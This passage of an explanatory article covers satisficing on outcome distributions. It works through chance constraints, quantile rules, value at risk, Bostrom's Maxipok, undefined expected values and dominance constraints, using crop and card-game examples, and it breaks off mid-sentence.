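# Satisficing on the Probability Distribution of Outcomes: Quantile Constraints, Survival Targets and the Choice of Thresholds

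## Satisficing, expected value and the distribution of outcomes

Satisficing on the probability distribution of outcomes is a way of choosing under uncertainty in which an agent (a person, a public body, a piece of software) accepts a plan if the full range of its possible results, with their probabilities, meets a stated standard. For a civilization, the standard might be at least a 99% chance of surviving the next 100 years and at least a 95% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Any plan that meets both targets is good enough, and the agent need not keep looking for the best one.

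The more familiar approach in economics and decision theory reduces each plan to a single number, its expected value or expected utility, and picks the plan with the highest number. The two approaches often pick the same plan. When they don't, it is usually because some plan carries a small chance of an enormous gain or of ruin.

### Averages, quantiles and three crops

The expected value of a plan is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a village can plant one of three crops, and the harvest depends on the weather as follows.

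| Crop | Possible harvests in tonnes | Expected value | Chance of at least 60 tonnes | Median | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 90 (25%), 100 (50%), 110 (25%) | 100 | 100% | 100 | 90 |
| Wheat | 50 (25%), 100 (50%), 150 (25%) | 100 | 75% | 100 | 50 |
| Squash | 0 (10%), 80 (80%), 360 (10%) | 100 | 90% | 80 | 0 |

All three crops have an expected value of 100 tonnes, so expected value alone gives a village no reason to prefer one to another. But most villages would have a reason to avoid squash, because it leaves them with nothing to eat one year in ten.

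The classic fix is to use expected utility. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a coin game, now known as the St. Petersburg paradox, whose prize doubles with every consecutive head. Its expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli argued that extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty, so people should average the money's usefulness, or utility, instead of the amount. If the utility of a harvest is, say, the square root of its tonnage, the expected utility is 9.99 for barley, 9.83 for wheat and 9.05 for squash, so the crops now have an order that matches common sense.

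Modern decision theory derives expected utility from conditions on preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. Its ranking of two gambles must stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. And no outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Utility in this sense already includes the agent's attitude to risk, which creates a problem discussed later.

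Expected utility still reduces each plan to one number, while cumulative probabilities describe the whole distribution. The cumulative probability at a given level is the chance that the outcome will be at or below that level. For wheat, it is zero below 50 tonnes, 25% from 50 to just under 100, 75% from 100 to just under 150, and 100% from 150 upward.

A quantile gives the same information in reverse, as the outcome that corresponds to a given probability. The 5% quantile is the highest level that a plan has at most a 5% chance of falling below, and the 50% quantile is the median. Requiring the 5% quantile to be at least 60 tonnes is therefore the same as requiring at least a 95% chance of 60 tonnes or more.

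Whether wheat or squash is the safer crop depends on which part of the distribution one looks at. Wheat has the better 5% quantile, at 50 tonnes compared with zero for squash, but squash has the better chance of reaching 60 tonnes.

### Simon's reasons for stopping at good enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the name "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", to the idea of settling for good enough. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, which offered it as an adjustment to the economic view of administrative choice as maximizing.

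Simon gave the fuller argument in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Under the standard theory, a chooser must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently and face no unforeseen outcomes. To maximize expected value, the chooser must also know the probability of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they often use a much cruder scale, on which an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The chooser's aspiration level is the line between the two.

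Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also replied that extra money may add so little beyond a certain point that classing prices as just satisfactory or unsatisfactory is a fair approximation to their true value. Neither reply applies to a seller who has both offers at once and values the extra money, so he should take the $25,000.

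Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search a decision requires, as Simon illustrated with chess. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight to a side, allows about 10^24 legal variations. A player can instead look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if one of them spoils it. Using this method on two middle-game positions, Simon found that he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions are a small sample and he called the estimate rough, but the gap is 22 orders of magnitude, so even a large error would leave a very large reduction.

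Computation is only one obstacle to finding the best option. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives two others that Simon identified: information about the alternatives is costly, and nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways of dealing with these limits. An analyst can simplify the problem until its optimum can be computed, or keep more of the real world in the model and settle for a solution that is only good enough. The optimum for the simplified problem may be a poor choice in the real world.

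These reasons all depend on the resources needed to gather information and compute, so they would not apply to an agent with unlimited information and computation. Such an agent might as well take the best option. A requirement on the outcome distribution therefore needs a further justification, and the crop example suggests where to find one. A village that knew every probability in the table exactly and had done every calculation could still object to a 10% chance of famine.

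### What has to be good enough

"Good enough" can apply to an outcome, to an expected value or to a distribution of outcomes. People call an agent that uses any of these standards a "satisficer", which can cause confusion because a plan can meet one standard and fail another.

Under Simon's 1955 rule, the chooser first marks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an option whose possible outcomes all lie within that set. If the village needs 60 tonnes to get through the winter, only barley qualifies. The guarantee is attractive, but even a tiny chance of an unsatisfactory outcome rules an option out. If barley had a one-in-a-million chance of blight, the village would have no acceptable crop. Plans that affect a whole country, or a century, nearly always carry some chance of disaster, so the rule will tend to reject them all.

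Satisficing on expected value has the opposite fault. If the village accepts any crop with an expected harvest of at least 95 tonnes, all three pass, including the one that brings famine one year in ten. The standard considers only the average harvest, which doesn't show the risk of famine.

A standard for the outcome distribution falls between these. If a plan must have a 95% chance of at least 60 tonnes, barley passes, while wheat (75%) and squash (90%) fail. If the required probability is lowered to 85%, squash passes too. This is in effect Simon's rule with "all possible outcomes" relaxed to "all but 5%" or "all but 15%". Operations researchers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint. Together, 60 tonnes and 95% form a threshold. The permitted 5% chance of failure is the risk allowance, and the plans that meet every requirement make up the acceptable set.

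The last two standards overlap, because a requirement on a single probability is also a requirement on an expected value. Suppose each harvest scores 1 if it reaches 60 tonnes and 0 if it does not. The expected value of this very crude score is exactly the probability of reaching 60 tonnes. An agent concerned with probabilities can also still be a maximizer. If it made the chance of reaching 60 tonnes as high as possible, regardless of the other effects, it would be a maximizer with the crude score as its utility.

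### The card game

The standards' recommendations differ much more in a card game from online debates about expected utility than in the crop example. A powerful and honest stranger offers the player cards from an infinite deck. Half of the cards carry a star, a tenth carry a skull, and the rest are blank. A star doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life, a skull kills them, and a blank does nothing. How many cards should the player draw?

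If the player's present utility is 1 and the utility of death is 0, one draw has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. Each further draw multiplies the expectation by 1.4, so a player who commits to n draws has an expected utility of 1.4^n and a survival probability of 0.9^n.

| Cards drawn | Expected utility | Chance of survival | Highest utility with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
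| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 90% | 2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 65.6% | 4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 53.1% | 2 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 47.8% | 0 |
| 20 | 837 | 12.2% | 0 |
| 50 | about 20 million | 0.5% | 0 |

A player who maximizes expected utility never stops drawing, because one more card always raises the expectation. Even if skulls replace most of the blanks and make up 49% of the deck, another draw still multiplies expected utility by 1.01. Every plan that stops is therefore worse than some plan that stops later, but never stopping is worthless, because the player then dies with probability 1.

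Satisficing does not help if "good enough" is defined by expected utility. A player who requires an expected utility of at least 100 must draw at least fourteen cards, and the chance of surviving fourteen draws is 23%.

A survival requirement applied to the whole game behaves quite differently. The player may draw no cards if survival must be at least 99% likely, one card if it must be at least 90% likely, and six if it must be at least 50% likely. The last column of the table shows a similar pattern without any survival requirement. Four cards give the player a slightly better than even chance of at least quadrupling their utility. By the seventh card, death is more likely than not and the median outcome is zero, although the expectation keeps rising.

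One can object that the word "utility" is misused in the game. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, doubling a player's utility means offering a prize good enough that the player would accept a 50% risk of death to get it. If no prize would persuade a player to take that risk, the stranger cannot double that player's utility. On that reading the game is no evidence against maximizing expected utility, since the offer presupposes preferences that favour drawing. The objection is sound, but the game is still evidence against maximizing the expectation of something that can be measured independently of the player's attitude to risk, such as years of happy life.

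Another reply is that utility has a ceiling, so the doublings must run out. This does end the drawing, but how soon depends on the ceiling. A gamble with survival probability s can be worth at most s times the ceiling, so expected utility by itself rules out a gamble only when s is low enough that this product is below the player's present utility. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the present level, a gamble with a 0.1% chance of survival could still break even.

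Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if, for any sure pay-off and any positive probability, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure pay-off. A theory that is reckless about years of happy life ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan above 100 further years for certain. In a forum discussion of *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post about repeated double-or-nothing bets, one participant noted that Beckstead and Thomas also find implausible consequences in the opposite view, which they call timidity. Roughly, a timid theory holds that past some point no improvement in the prize, however great, can justify even a slight fall in the chance of winning it.

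Anyone who wants to stop has trouble saying where. Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, based on an argument by Wei Dai, gives a version of this problem. The player starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years. Each trade multiplies the survival probability by 0.999999 and raises the lifespan from L years to 10^L years. Every trade looks favourable, even to a player whose utility grows only with the logarithm of lifespan. After about 2.3 billion trades, the player's chance of surviving the next hour is 1 in 10^1000. To avoid that result, the player must refuse some particular trade, but no trade looks much worse than the one before it.

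A survival requirement determines which trade or card to refuse, but it does not explain the choice. The seventh card carries the same 10% risk of death and the same even chance of a doubling as the sixth. The 50% requirement rules it out only because of the risks the player has already agreed to run. The requirement also leaves open which of the permitted plans to follow. At 50%, seven plans are acceptable, from taking no cards to taking six. Designers of aspiration-based agents, which are AI systems that aim at a target instead of a maximum, face the same kind of choice.

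The rules of the game do not determine what chance of survival a player should require. A contented player might insist on 90%, while a player with a terminal illness might consider 50% more than enough. If the skull killed everyone and not just the player, somebody would have to choose the percentage for everyone else, and the composition of the deck does not determine who should choose or what they should choose.

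## One outcome level and one required probability

The simplest requirement on an outcome distribution sets only an outcome level and a probability, such as "at least a 95% chance of at least 60 tonnes". In 1959 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming, the branch of operations research that deals with such rules. The planner looks for the best plan among those that meet a condition with at least a stated probability. Engineers now use the method for tasks such as scheduling production under uncertain demand.

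If X is the uncertain outcome, x the required level and α the risk allowance, the chance constraint is

P(X ≥ x) ≥ 1 − α.

As with the village's crops, this is the same as requiring the α quantile of X to be at least x.

The equivalence depends on which definition of a quantile is used. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish a lower quantile from an upper one, and the two can differ when outcomes are discrete. Suppose a crop fails completely in exactly 5% of years and yields 80 tonnes in the rest. Its lower 5% quantile is 0 and its upper 5% quantile is 80. The crop has a 95% chance of yielding at least 60 tonnes, so the upper quantile is the one that matches the constraint.

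For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the constraint becomes

mean − z × standard deviation ≥ x,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% allowance and 2.326 for a 1% allowance. A crop with a mean of 100 tonnes can therefore have a standard deviation of up to 24.3 tonnes if the village wants a 95% chance of 60 tonnes, and up to 17.2 if it wants 99%. Real distributions often have fatter tails than the normal. A planner who knows the mean and standard deviation but nothing about the shape needs z = √((1 − α)/α), which is 4.36 at 5% and 9.95 at 1%. At 99%, the largest safe standard deviation then drops from 17.2 tonnes to 4.0, so much of the apparent safety came from the assumption of normality.

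### Three rules that use a threshold

A. D. Roy (1952) proposed choosing the plan with the smallest chance of falling below a fixed outcome level. Lester Telser (1955) fixed both the level and the largest acceptable chance of falling below it, then chose the plan with the highest mean among those that met this limit. Kataoka (1963) fixed only the acceptable chance and chose the plan with the highest outcome level at that chance of falling short, which is the plan with the highest quantile at that probability.

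These rules can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose the village has three new crops with normally distributed harvests.

| Crop | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 60 tonnes | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oats | 80 | 8 | 0.6% | 66.8 |
| Rye | 100 | 18 | 1.3% | 70.4 |
| Maize | 110 | 28 | 3.7% | 63.9 |

The village plants oats under Roy's rule with 60 tonnes as the level, maize under Telser's rule with a 5% allowance, and rye under Kataoka's rule, also at 5%. It could plant any of the three if its only requirement were a 95% chance of at least 60 tonnes.

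The economist Charles Manski studied a more general form of Roy's and Kataoka's rules in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986). He traces the idea of maximizing the probability of passing a level back at least to Cramér in 1930, and shows that a person who maximizes a higher quantile is more willing to take risks. In the crop example, maximizing the 1% quantile leads to oats (61.4 tonnes), the 5% quantile to rye, and the 25% quantile to maize (91.1 tonnes). The choice of percentage therefore determines a person's attitude to risk, as the curvature of the utility function does in the standard theory.

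Both rules use only the order of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. If the village replaced tonnes with their square roots, or any other score that kept the harvests in the same order, it would plant the same crop. This helps when outcomes have a natural order but no natural scale, as with exam grades or careers. Telser's rule lacks this advantage because it uses the mean. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives five conditions on preferences that characterize a quantile maximizer. She also reports a result by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use order alone and never rank a plan below one that it matches or beats at every level.

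Comparing options by a single quantile produces many ties. In the card game, drawing four cards and drawing five both give a median utility of 4, so a player who maximizes the median is indifferent between them. More awkwardly, a village that looked only at the 5% quantile would be indifferent between two crops that matched at that quantile, even if one yielded more in every good year. Manski calls this feature disagreeable and adds tie-breakers, so that the agent turns to another criterion whenever the main one produces a tie.

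### Reaching a level is a form of expected utility

Roy's rule is a special case of expected utility maximization. Its utility function is the crude score from the crop example, a step function that equals 1 if the outcome reaches the level and 0 if it misses.

Conversely, Castagnoli and Li Calzi's *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996) shows that we can read any bounded, increasing utility function, once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Suppose the village doesn't know whether it will need 60 tonnes or 90, and thinks each equally likely. A harvest of 80 tonnes has a 50% chance of being enough, so its utility is 0.5. A harvest of 100 tonnes is certainly enough, so its utility is 1. Averaging these utilities over the possible harvests gives the overall chance that the village has enough food. For the three original crops, that chance is 100%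 for barley, 75% for wheat and 50% for squash. Wheat now ranks above squash, whereas squash ranked higher, at 90% to 75%, when the village knew it needed 60 tonnes.

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the result to Leonard Savage's version of the theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. An observer could not tell whether an agent who obeys Savage's axioms is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend describing decisions in terms of targets partly because people find targets easier to think about than utilities.

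The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the outcome. If a hard winter ruins the harvest and makes the village hungrier, the utility of 80 tonnes depends on the winter, and a single utility function for tonnes is no longer enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that none of their accounts of what the target represents fully convinces them.

An agent that maximizes its probability of success will spend any amount of money or effort to raise it from 99.98% to 99.99%, unless its definition of success includes those costs.

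An agent can maximize a quantile by solving a series of step-utility problems, although quantile maximization is not itself expected-utility maximization. Gilbert and colleagues do this with a binary search. The agent picks a level halfway between the worst and best possible outcomes and finds the plan most likely to reach it. If that plan reaches the level with at least the required probability, the agent tries a higher level, and otherwise a lower one. Each round halves the remaining range, so if harvests run from 0 to 360 tonnes, nine rounds are enough to find the highest achievable 5% quantile to within a tonne.

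### Why a cap on ruin breaks the independence axiom

Telser's rule is different, because no utility function can reproduce it. Suppose a planner caps the probability of ruin at 1% and otherwise maximizes the mean. Plan L has a 2% chance of ruin and a mean of 100, while Plan M has no chance of ruin and a mean of 50. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the planner gets the chosen plan or a plan worth 0 with no risk of ruin.

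| Option | Chance of ruin | Mean | Within the 1% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2% | 100 | No |
| M | 0% | 50 | Yes |
| L on heads, safe plan on tails | 1% | 50 | Yes |
| M on heads, safe plan on tails | 0% | 25 | Yes |

Without the coin, the planner chooses M because L breaks the cap. With the coin, both plans are permitted, so the planner chooses L, which has the higher mean. This reversal violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion must not change their order. A planner who maximized expected utility could not reverse the choice, because mixing halves the expected utility of both plans and adds the same amount to each.

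The rule also violates their condition that no outcome may be so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The rule ranks a plan with exactly a 1% chance of ruin and a mean of 100 above M. If the plan's chance of ruin rises by one in a billion, the rule ranks it below M, no matter how high its mean is.

How much this matters depends on why one accepts the independence axiom. Its defenders can point out that the coin makes no difference to the choice between L and M. If it lands tails, the planner gets the safe plan either way, and if it lands heads, the planner faces the original choice, in which M was better. The planner can answer that the cap applies to the total risk of ruin, and that tossing the coin cuts that risk from 2% to 1%. Manski counts any consistent ordering of outcome distributions as rational and treats expected utility as one tightly specified model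 among several. On that view the cap is acceptable, but the planner must still justify setting it at 1%.

### What one threshold leaves out

A single threshold does not measure how far a plan falls short when it fails. If two crops each yield at least 60 tonnes in 96% of years, both meet the 95% requirement, even if the first yields 59 tonnes in the remaining 4% and the second yields nothing. The threshold also does not distinguish between yields above 60 tonnes, so 61 tonnes counts the same as 300.

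Maximizing the probability can then lead to reckless choices. Suppose the village is certain to harvest 59 tonnes if it plants as usual, but can try a seed with a 10% chance of yielding 60 tonnes and a 90% chance of yielding nothing. Under Roy's rule it should gamble, because a 10% chance of reaching 60 tonnes is better than no chance. But if 59 tonnes would leave the village only a little hungry, it has no reason to accept that gamble.

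Financial firms face the same problem with value at risk, a widely used measure of potential losses that Gilbert and colleagues identify as a quantile. The 95% value at risk is the smallest loss that a portfolio has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. An alternative, expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. Suppose a bank can lend 200 to one borrower or 100 to each of two, and each borrower independently has a 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing.

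| Lending | Chance of some loss | 95% value at risk | Expected shortfall in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to one borrower | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| 200 to one borrower | 4% | 0 | 160 |
| 100 to each of two borrowers | 7.8% | 100 | 103.2 |

Each loan of 100 has a value at risk of zero, but the two together have a value at risk of 100. Value at risk therefore fails subadditivity, the condition that the measured risk of two positions combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. A bank that judged risk by this measure would prefer to lend the whole 200 to one borrower, although that makes a loss of 200 twenty-five times as likely (4% compared with 0.16%). This fits Rostek's warning that quantile maximization does not capture a preference for diversification and is unsuitable where the spread of outcomes matters.

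Expected shortfall ranks the loans sensibly in this example, and it is always subadditive. It belongs to a larger family of criteria that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, show that an investor can use linear quantile regression, a standard statistical technique, to find the best portfolio under a general form of this pessimistic weighting.

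But expected shortfall requires more information than a quantile does. The planner must assign a number to every bad outcome, including the very worst, and the average of those numbers must exist. The extra information also adds nothing if all failures are equally bad, as they are when the only possible outcomes are "humanity survives" and "humanity goes extinct". The remaining objection then concerns the differences among futures in which humanity survives.

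### Bostrom's "OK outcome" rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule he calls Maxipok, under which an agent pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Maxipok applies Roy's rule to the whole future, with a utility of 1 for an OK outcome and 0 for anything else.

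*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, objects to maxipok on the grounds that the value of the future may take many different levels. In its main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would reduce the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If survival without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the government because it makes survival more likely.

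The article splits the effect of an action into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of an ordinary surviving future, here 0.01 × 1 = +0.01. The trajectory impact is the change in the value of a surviving future multiplied by the new probability of avoiding catastrophe, here 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Maxipok includes only the existential impact, so it leaves out the loss of 0.05.

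The rule would be nearly right if futures fell into two tight clusters, one almost worthless and one extremely good, and no action could move them outside those clusters. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best course over time. Futures might also form two clusters if value has a fairly low ceiling that most surviving civilizations would come close to.

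*Beyond Existential Risk* finds these arguments inadequate. A permanent dictator, for example, might know what is good but not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. The resulting society could be anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. Different groups could also divide the future's resources, producing an intermediate amount of value if some used them well and others badly.

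The objection succeeds against Maxipok as an exact rule for anyone who cares about the expected value of the future. It is weaker against Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom presented it, because estimates such as "5% worse for ever" are very hard to make. The example also shows how requiring a probability differs from maximizing it. If survival need only be 99% likely, both options are acceptable, and the planner can reject the world government for its authoritarianism. If survival must be 99.5% likely, the planner has to choose the world government, as under Maxipok. The requirement therefore avoids the bad recommendation only if it is set low enough.

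### When the expected value of the future does not exist

The case against Maxipok assumes that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that it probably doesn't, at least for people who add up the value of all lives and count them equally whenever they occur.

A mean can fail to exist even if every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of winning 8/3, a 1/16 chance of losing 4, and so on. Multiplying each pay-off by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The sum of this series depends on the order of its terms, which can be rearranged to give any total. The game's outcomes have no privileged order, so the game has no expected value.

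Wilkinson thinks it is debatable whether anyone must assign a positive probability to such a game being played, so he offers a more realistic model. In it, humanity spreads into isolated clusters, perhaps on planets so far apart that a disaster on one cannot affect the others. Each cluster may found new clusters or die out, and is at least as likely to found one as to die out. The average year of life in a cluster may be good or bad. The probability density of a total value v then shrinks in proportion to 1/|v|^1.5 when |v| is large. This is too slow for the mean to exist, because the upper half of the distribution contributes plus infinity and the lower half contributes minus infinity.

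Any positive probability that the model is right makes the overall expected value undefined, even though growth without limit may be physically impossible. Expected value theory then cannot even rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, if the two options leave the same uncertainty about the distant future.

Quantiles don't have this problem because, as Manski notes, they always exist and are finite. The Agnesi game, another of Wilkinson's examples, has a bell-like distribution whose tails are so fat that it has no mean, but its median is 0 and its 5% quantile is about −6.3. It has a 96.8% chance of a result no worse than −10, so it satisfies a 95% requirement at that level. Roy's and Kataoka's rules still work here, but Telser's does not because it needs a mean. Expected shortfall is infinite.

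Wilkinson considers expected utility with an attitude to risk that shrinks extreme values until the average exists, but finds it unsatisfying, partly because there are strong arguments for risk neutrality in moral decisions. He proposes Invariant Value Theory, which uses all the quantiles, rather than a quantile constraint. To compare two plans, one subtracts each quantile of one plan from the same quantile of the other, averages the differences while leaving out a small fraction of the probability at each end, and takes the limit as that fraction shrinks to zero. If saving a life adds the same amount b to every outcome, every quantile rises by b, so the plan that includes saving the life is better by b.

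The theory gives much more extreme advice about extinction. If the distant future is even slightly more likely to be good than bad in Wilkinson's model, the theory ranks any reduction in extinction risk as infinitely better than any finite benefit to people alive today. If the future is slightly more likely to be bad, the same holds for any increase in the risk. A requirement on one quantile avoids this conclusion because further improvement counts for nothing once a plan meets the requirement.

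## Several thresholds and constraints on the whole distribution

A single threshold ignores the size of a shortfall. The simplest fix is to add a second, lower threshold. A village that wants a 95% chance of at least 60 tonnes might also require a 99% chance of at least 30. This rules out a crop that yields nothing in its worst 4% of years, but not one that yields 59 tonnes in those years. The village can also add a higher threshold, perhaps a 50% chance of at least 100 tonnes, so that a plan has to offer decent prospects as well as safety.

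An extra threshold changes nothing if another one already implies it. For example, a village that requires a 99% chance of at least 60 tonnes does not need to also require a 95% chance of at least 30. In a useful set of thresholds, the required probability therefore falls as the level rises.

Thresholds can also apply to different outcomes, such as grain and water. The village can require a 95% chance of enough grain and a 95% chance of enough water, or it can require a 95% chance of enough of both in the same year. Operations researchers call the second requirement a joint chance constraint. It is stricter, because two separate 5% allowances let one supply or the other fail in up to 10% of years. A crude but safe way to meet it is the Bonferroni approximation, which splits the joint allowance into, say, 2.5% for each supply. This is overcautious if grain and water tend to fail together.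 *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of planning with partly unknown probabilities, describes a closer approximation that did better than Bonferroni in a study of a hydroelectric reservoir.

### A coin toss between two unacceptable plans

A requirement on one probability is also a requirement on one expected value, as the crude score for harvests showed, but requirements at two thresholds together are not. Suppose a planner regards a score below 0 as ruinous and a score below 10 as disappointing. The planner requires the chance of a score below 0 to be at most 1% and the chance of a score below 10 to be at most 20%.

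| Option | Chance of less than 0 | Chance of less than 10 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | 2% | 10% | No, too much risk of ruin |
| Plan G | 0% | 25% | No, too much risk of disappointment |
| Fair coin: F on heads, G on tails | 1% | 17.5% | Yes |

Each plan fails on its own, but choosing between them at random passes if the probability of choosing F is between a third and a half.

If the only rule is a single threshold, a coin toss between two distributions that fail the rule also fails it. Suppose the rule is that the chance of falling below some level must be at most α, and that F and G have chances f and g, both greater than α. If the coin selects F with probability p and G otherwise, the overall chance of falling below the level is p × f + (1 − p) × g. This is a weighted average of two numbers greater than α, so it is also greater than α.

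The same proof covers every utility function. Suppose the planner accepts a plan only if its expected utility is at least c. If F and G both have expected utilities below c, any coin toss between them has an expected utility between theirs, which is also below c. The planner must therefore reject every coin toss between two rejected plans. But such a coin toss can meet both thresholds, so no utility function with a single cut-off can reproduce the two-threshold rule.

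A coin toss between two acceptable plans is always acceptable, however many thresholds there are. For each threshold, the coin toss gives the average of the two plans' probabilities, and if both are within the limit, their average is too.

Replacing the thresholds with penalties doesn't work either. Suppose F has a mean of 40 and G a mean of 30, and the planner subtracts a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk. If the penalty is 5 for the risk of falling below 0 and zero for the other risk, F scores 40 − 10 = 30 and G scores 30. The coin toss has a mean of 35 and a 1% risk of falling below 0, so it scores 30 too. The planner picks G if the penalty is slightly higher and F if it is slightly lower. Whatever the two penalties are, the coin toss scores exactly halfway between the plans, so it can tie with them but never beat them both.

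Telser's rule violates the independence axiom by combining a cap on risk with a preference for a higher mean, but here two caps violate it without any maximizing. The earlier objection to the coin toss applies here too, since the planner still ends up with F or G.

The planner has a good answer if the plan covers many cases. A ministry responsible for 1,000 villages could assign F to 500 and G to 500. On average, 10 villages would fall below 0 and 175 below 10, which is within both limits. A planner for a single village and a single harvest can't appeal to averages, and has to argue that uncertainty about a coin toss counts the same as uncertainty about the weather. Randomized policies are nevertheless common in planning under constraints.

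### Limiting every size of shortfall

Even with thresholds at 60 and 30 tonnes, the village treats a harvest of 31 tonnes like one of 59, and a harvest of zero like one of 29. More thresholds narrow the ranges of harvests that the village treats alike, and a continuous curve of thresholds eliminates them.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Optimization Under Probabilistic Envelope Constraints*, studied such curves. Their envelope constraint limits the probability of every size of shortfall:

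P(X < x − s) ≤ α(s) for every s ≥ 0,

where x is the target, s is the size of the shortfall and α(s) is a risk allowance that shrinks as s grows. With a target of 60 tonnes, the village might allow a 5% chance of any shortfall, a 2.5% chance of a shortfall greater than 30 tonnes, and so on down a straight line to zero at 60 tonnes.

An envelope can also limit the average shortfall, which equals the area under the curve of P(shortfall > s). In this example the area under the allowance is ½ × 60 × 0.05 = 1.5 tonnes, so the average shortfall is at most 1.5 tonnes a year. A single 5% threshold would permit twice that, because the harvest could be zero in every bad year. The average is limited only if the allowance shrinks quickly enough as s grows. For outcomes with no lower limit, an allowance that shrinks in proportion to 1/s has infinite area under it, and a gamble such as Wilkinson's Agnesi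 game can meet the requirement without having a mean.

How much the extra thresholds add depends on what the planner knows about the distribution's shape. Suppose a crop has a mean yield of 100 tonnes, and consider three points on an envelope.

| Requirement | Largest standard deviation if the distribution is normal | Largest standard deviation if the shape is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% below 60 tonnes | 24.3 | 9.2 |
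| At most 2% below 40 tonnes | 29.2 | 8.6 |
| At most 1% below 20 tonnes | 34.4 | 8.0 |

If the distribution is normal, the requirement at 60 tonnes is the strictest and implies the others, so the village could drop them. If the distribution's shape is unknown, the requirement at 20 tonnes is the strictest, so the lower thresholds matter more when a planner knows less about the tail.

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu and colleagues showed that when a planner knows only the means and variances, an envelope constraint is equivalent to comprehensive robust optimization, which uses no probabilities. In ordinary robust optimization, the planner requires the plan to work in every circumstance within a chosen set and ignores all others. The comprehensive version also covers circumstances outside the set, but allows larger shortfalls the further a circumstance is from the set.

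The drawback is that somebody has to choose the whole curve, and justifying infinitely many percentages seems even harder than justifying two. Safety regulators choose a similar curve when they set limits on how often accidents of each severity may happen. When the levels are dates, the curve is a survival curve.

### Doing at least as well as a benchmark

A curve can come from an existing plan. Suppose the village's old crop yields 50 tonnes in 25% of years, 90 in 50% and 110 in 25%. The village could require any new crop to be at least as likely as the old one to reach every level of harvest, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

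Barley (90, 100 and 110 tonnes) and wheat (50, 100 and 150) pass because each yields at least as much as the old crop at every quantile. Squash fails because it has a 10% chance of yielding nothing. In 2003 Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced optimization problems with dominance constraints, in which a planner considers only plans that dominate a benchmark and chooses among them by some other goal, such as low cost.

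Everyone who prefers more to less will accept a plan that dominates the benchmark. To see why, imagine a lottery that draws a percentile q at random between 0 and 1 and pays each plan's outcome at that percentile. The payments from each plan have exactly that plan's distribution. If A dominates B, then A's payment is at least as high at every percentile, and so is its utility for anyone whose utility never falls as the outcome rises. Averaging over the percentiles gives

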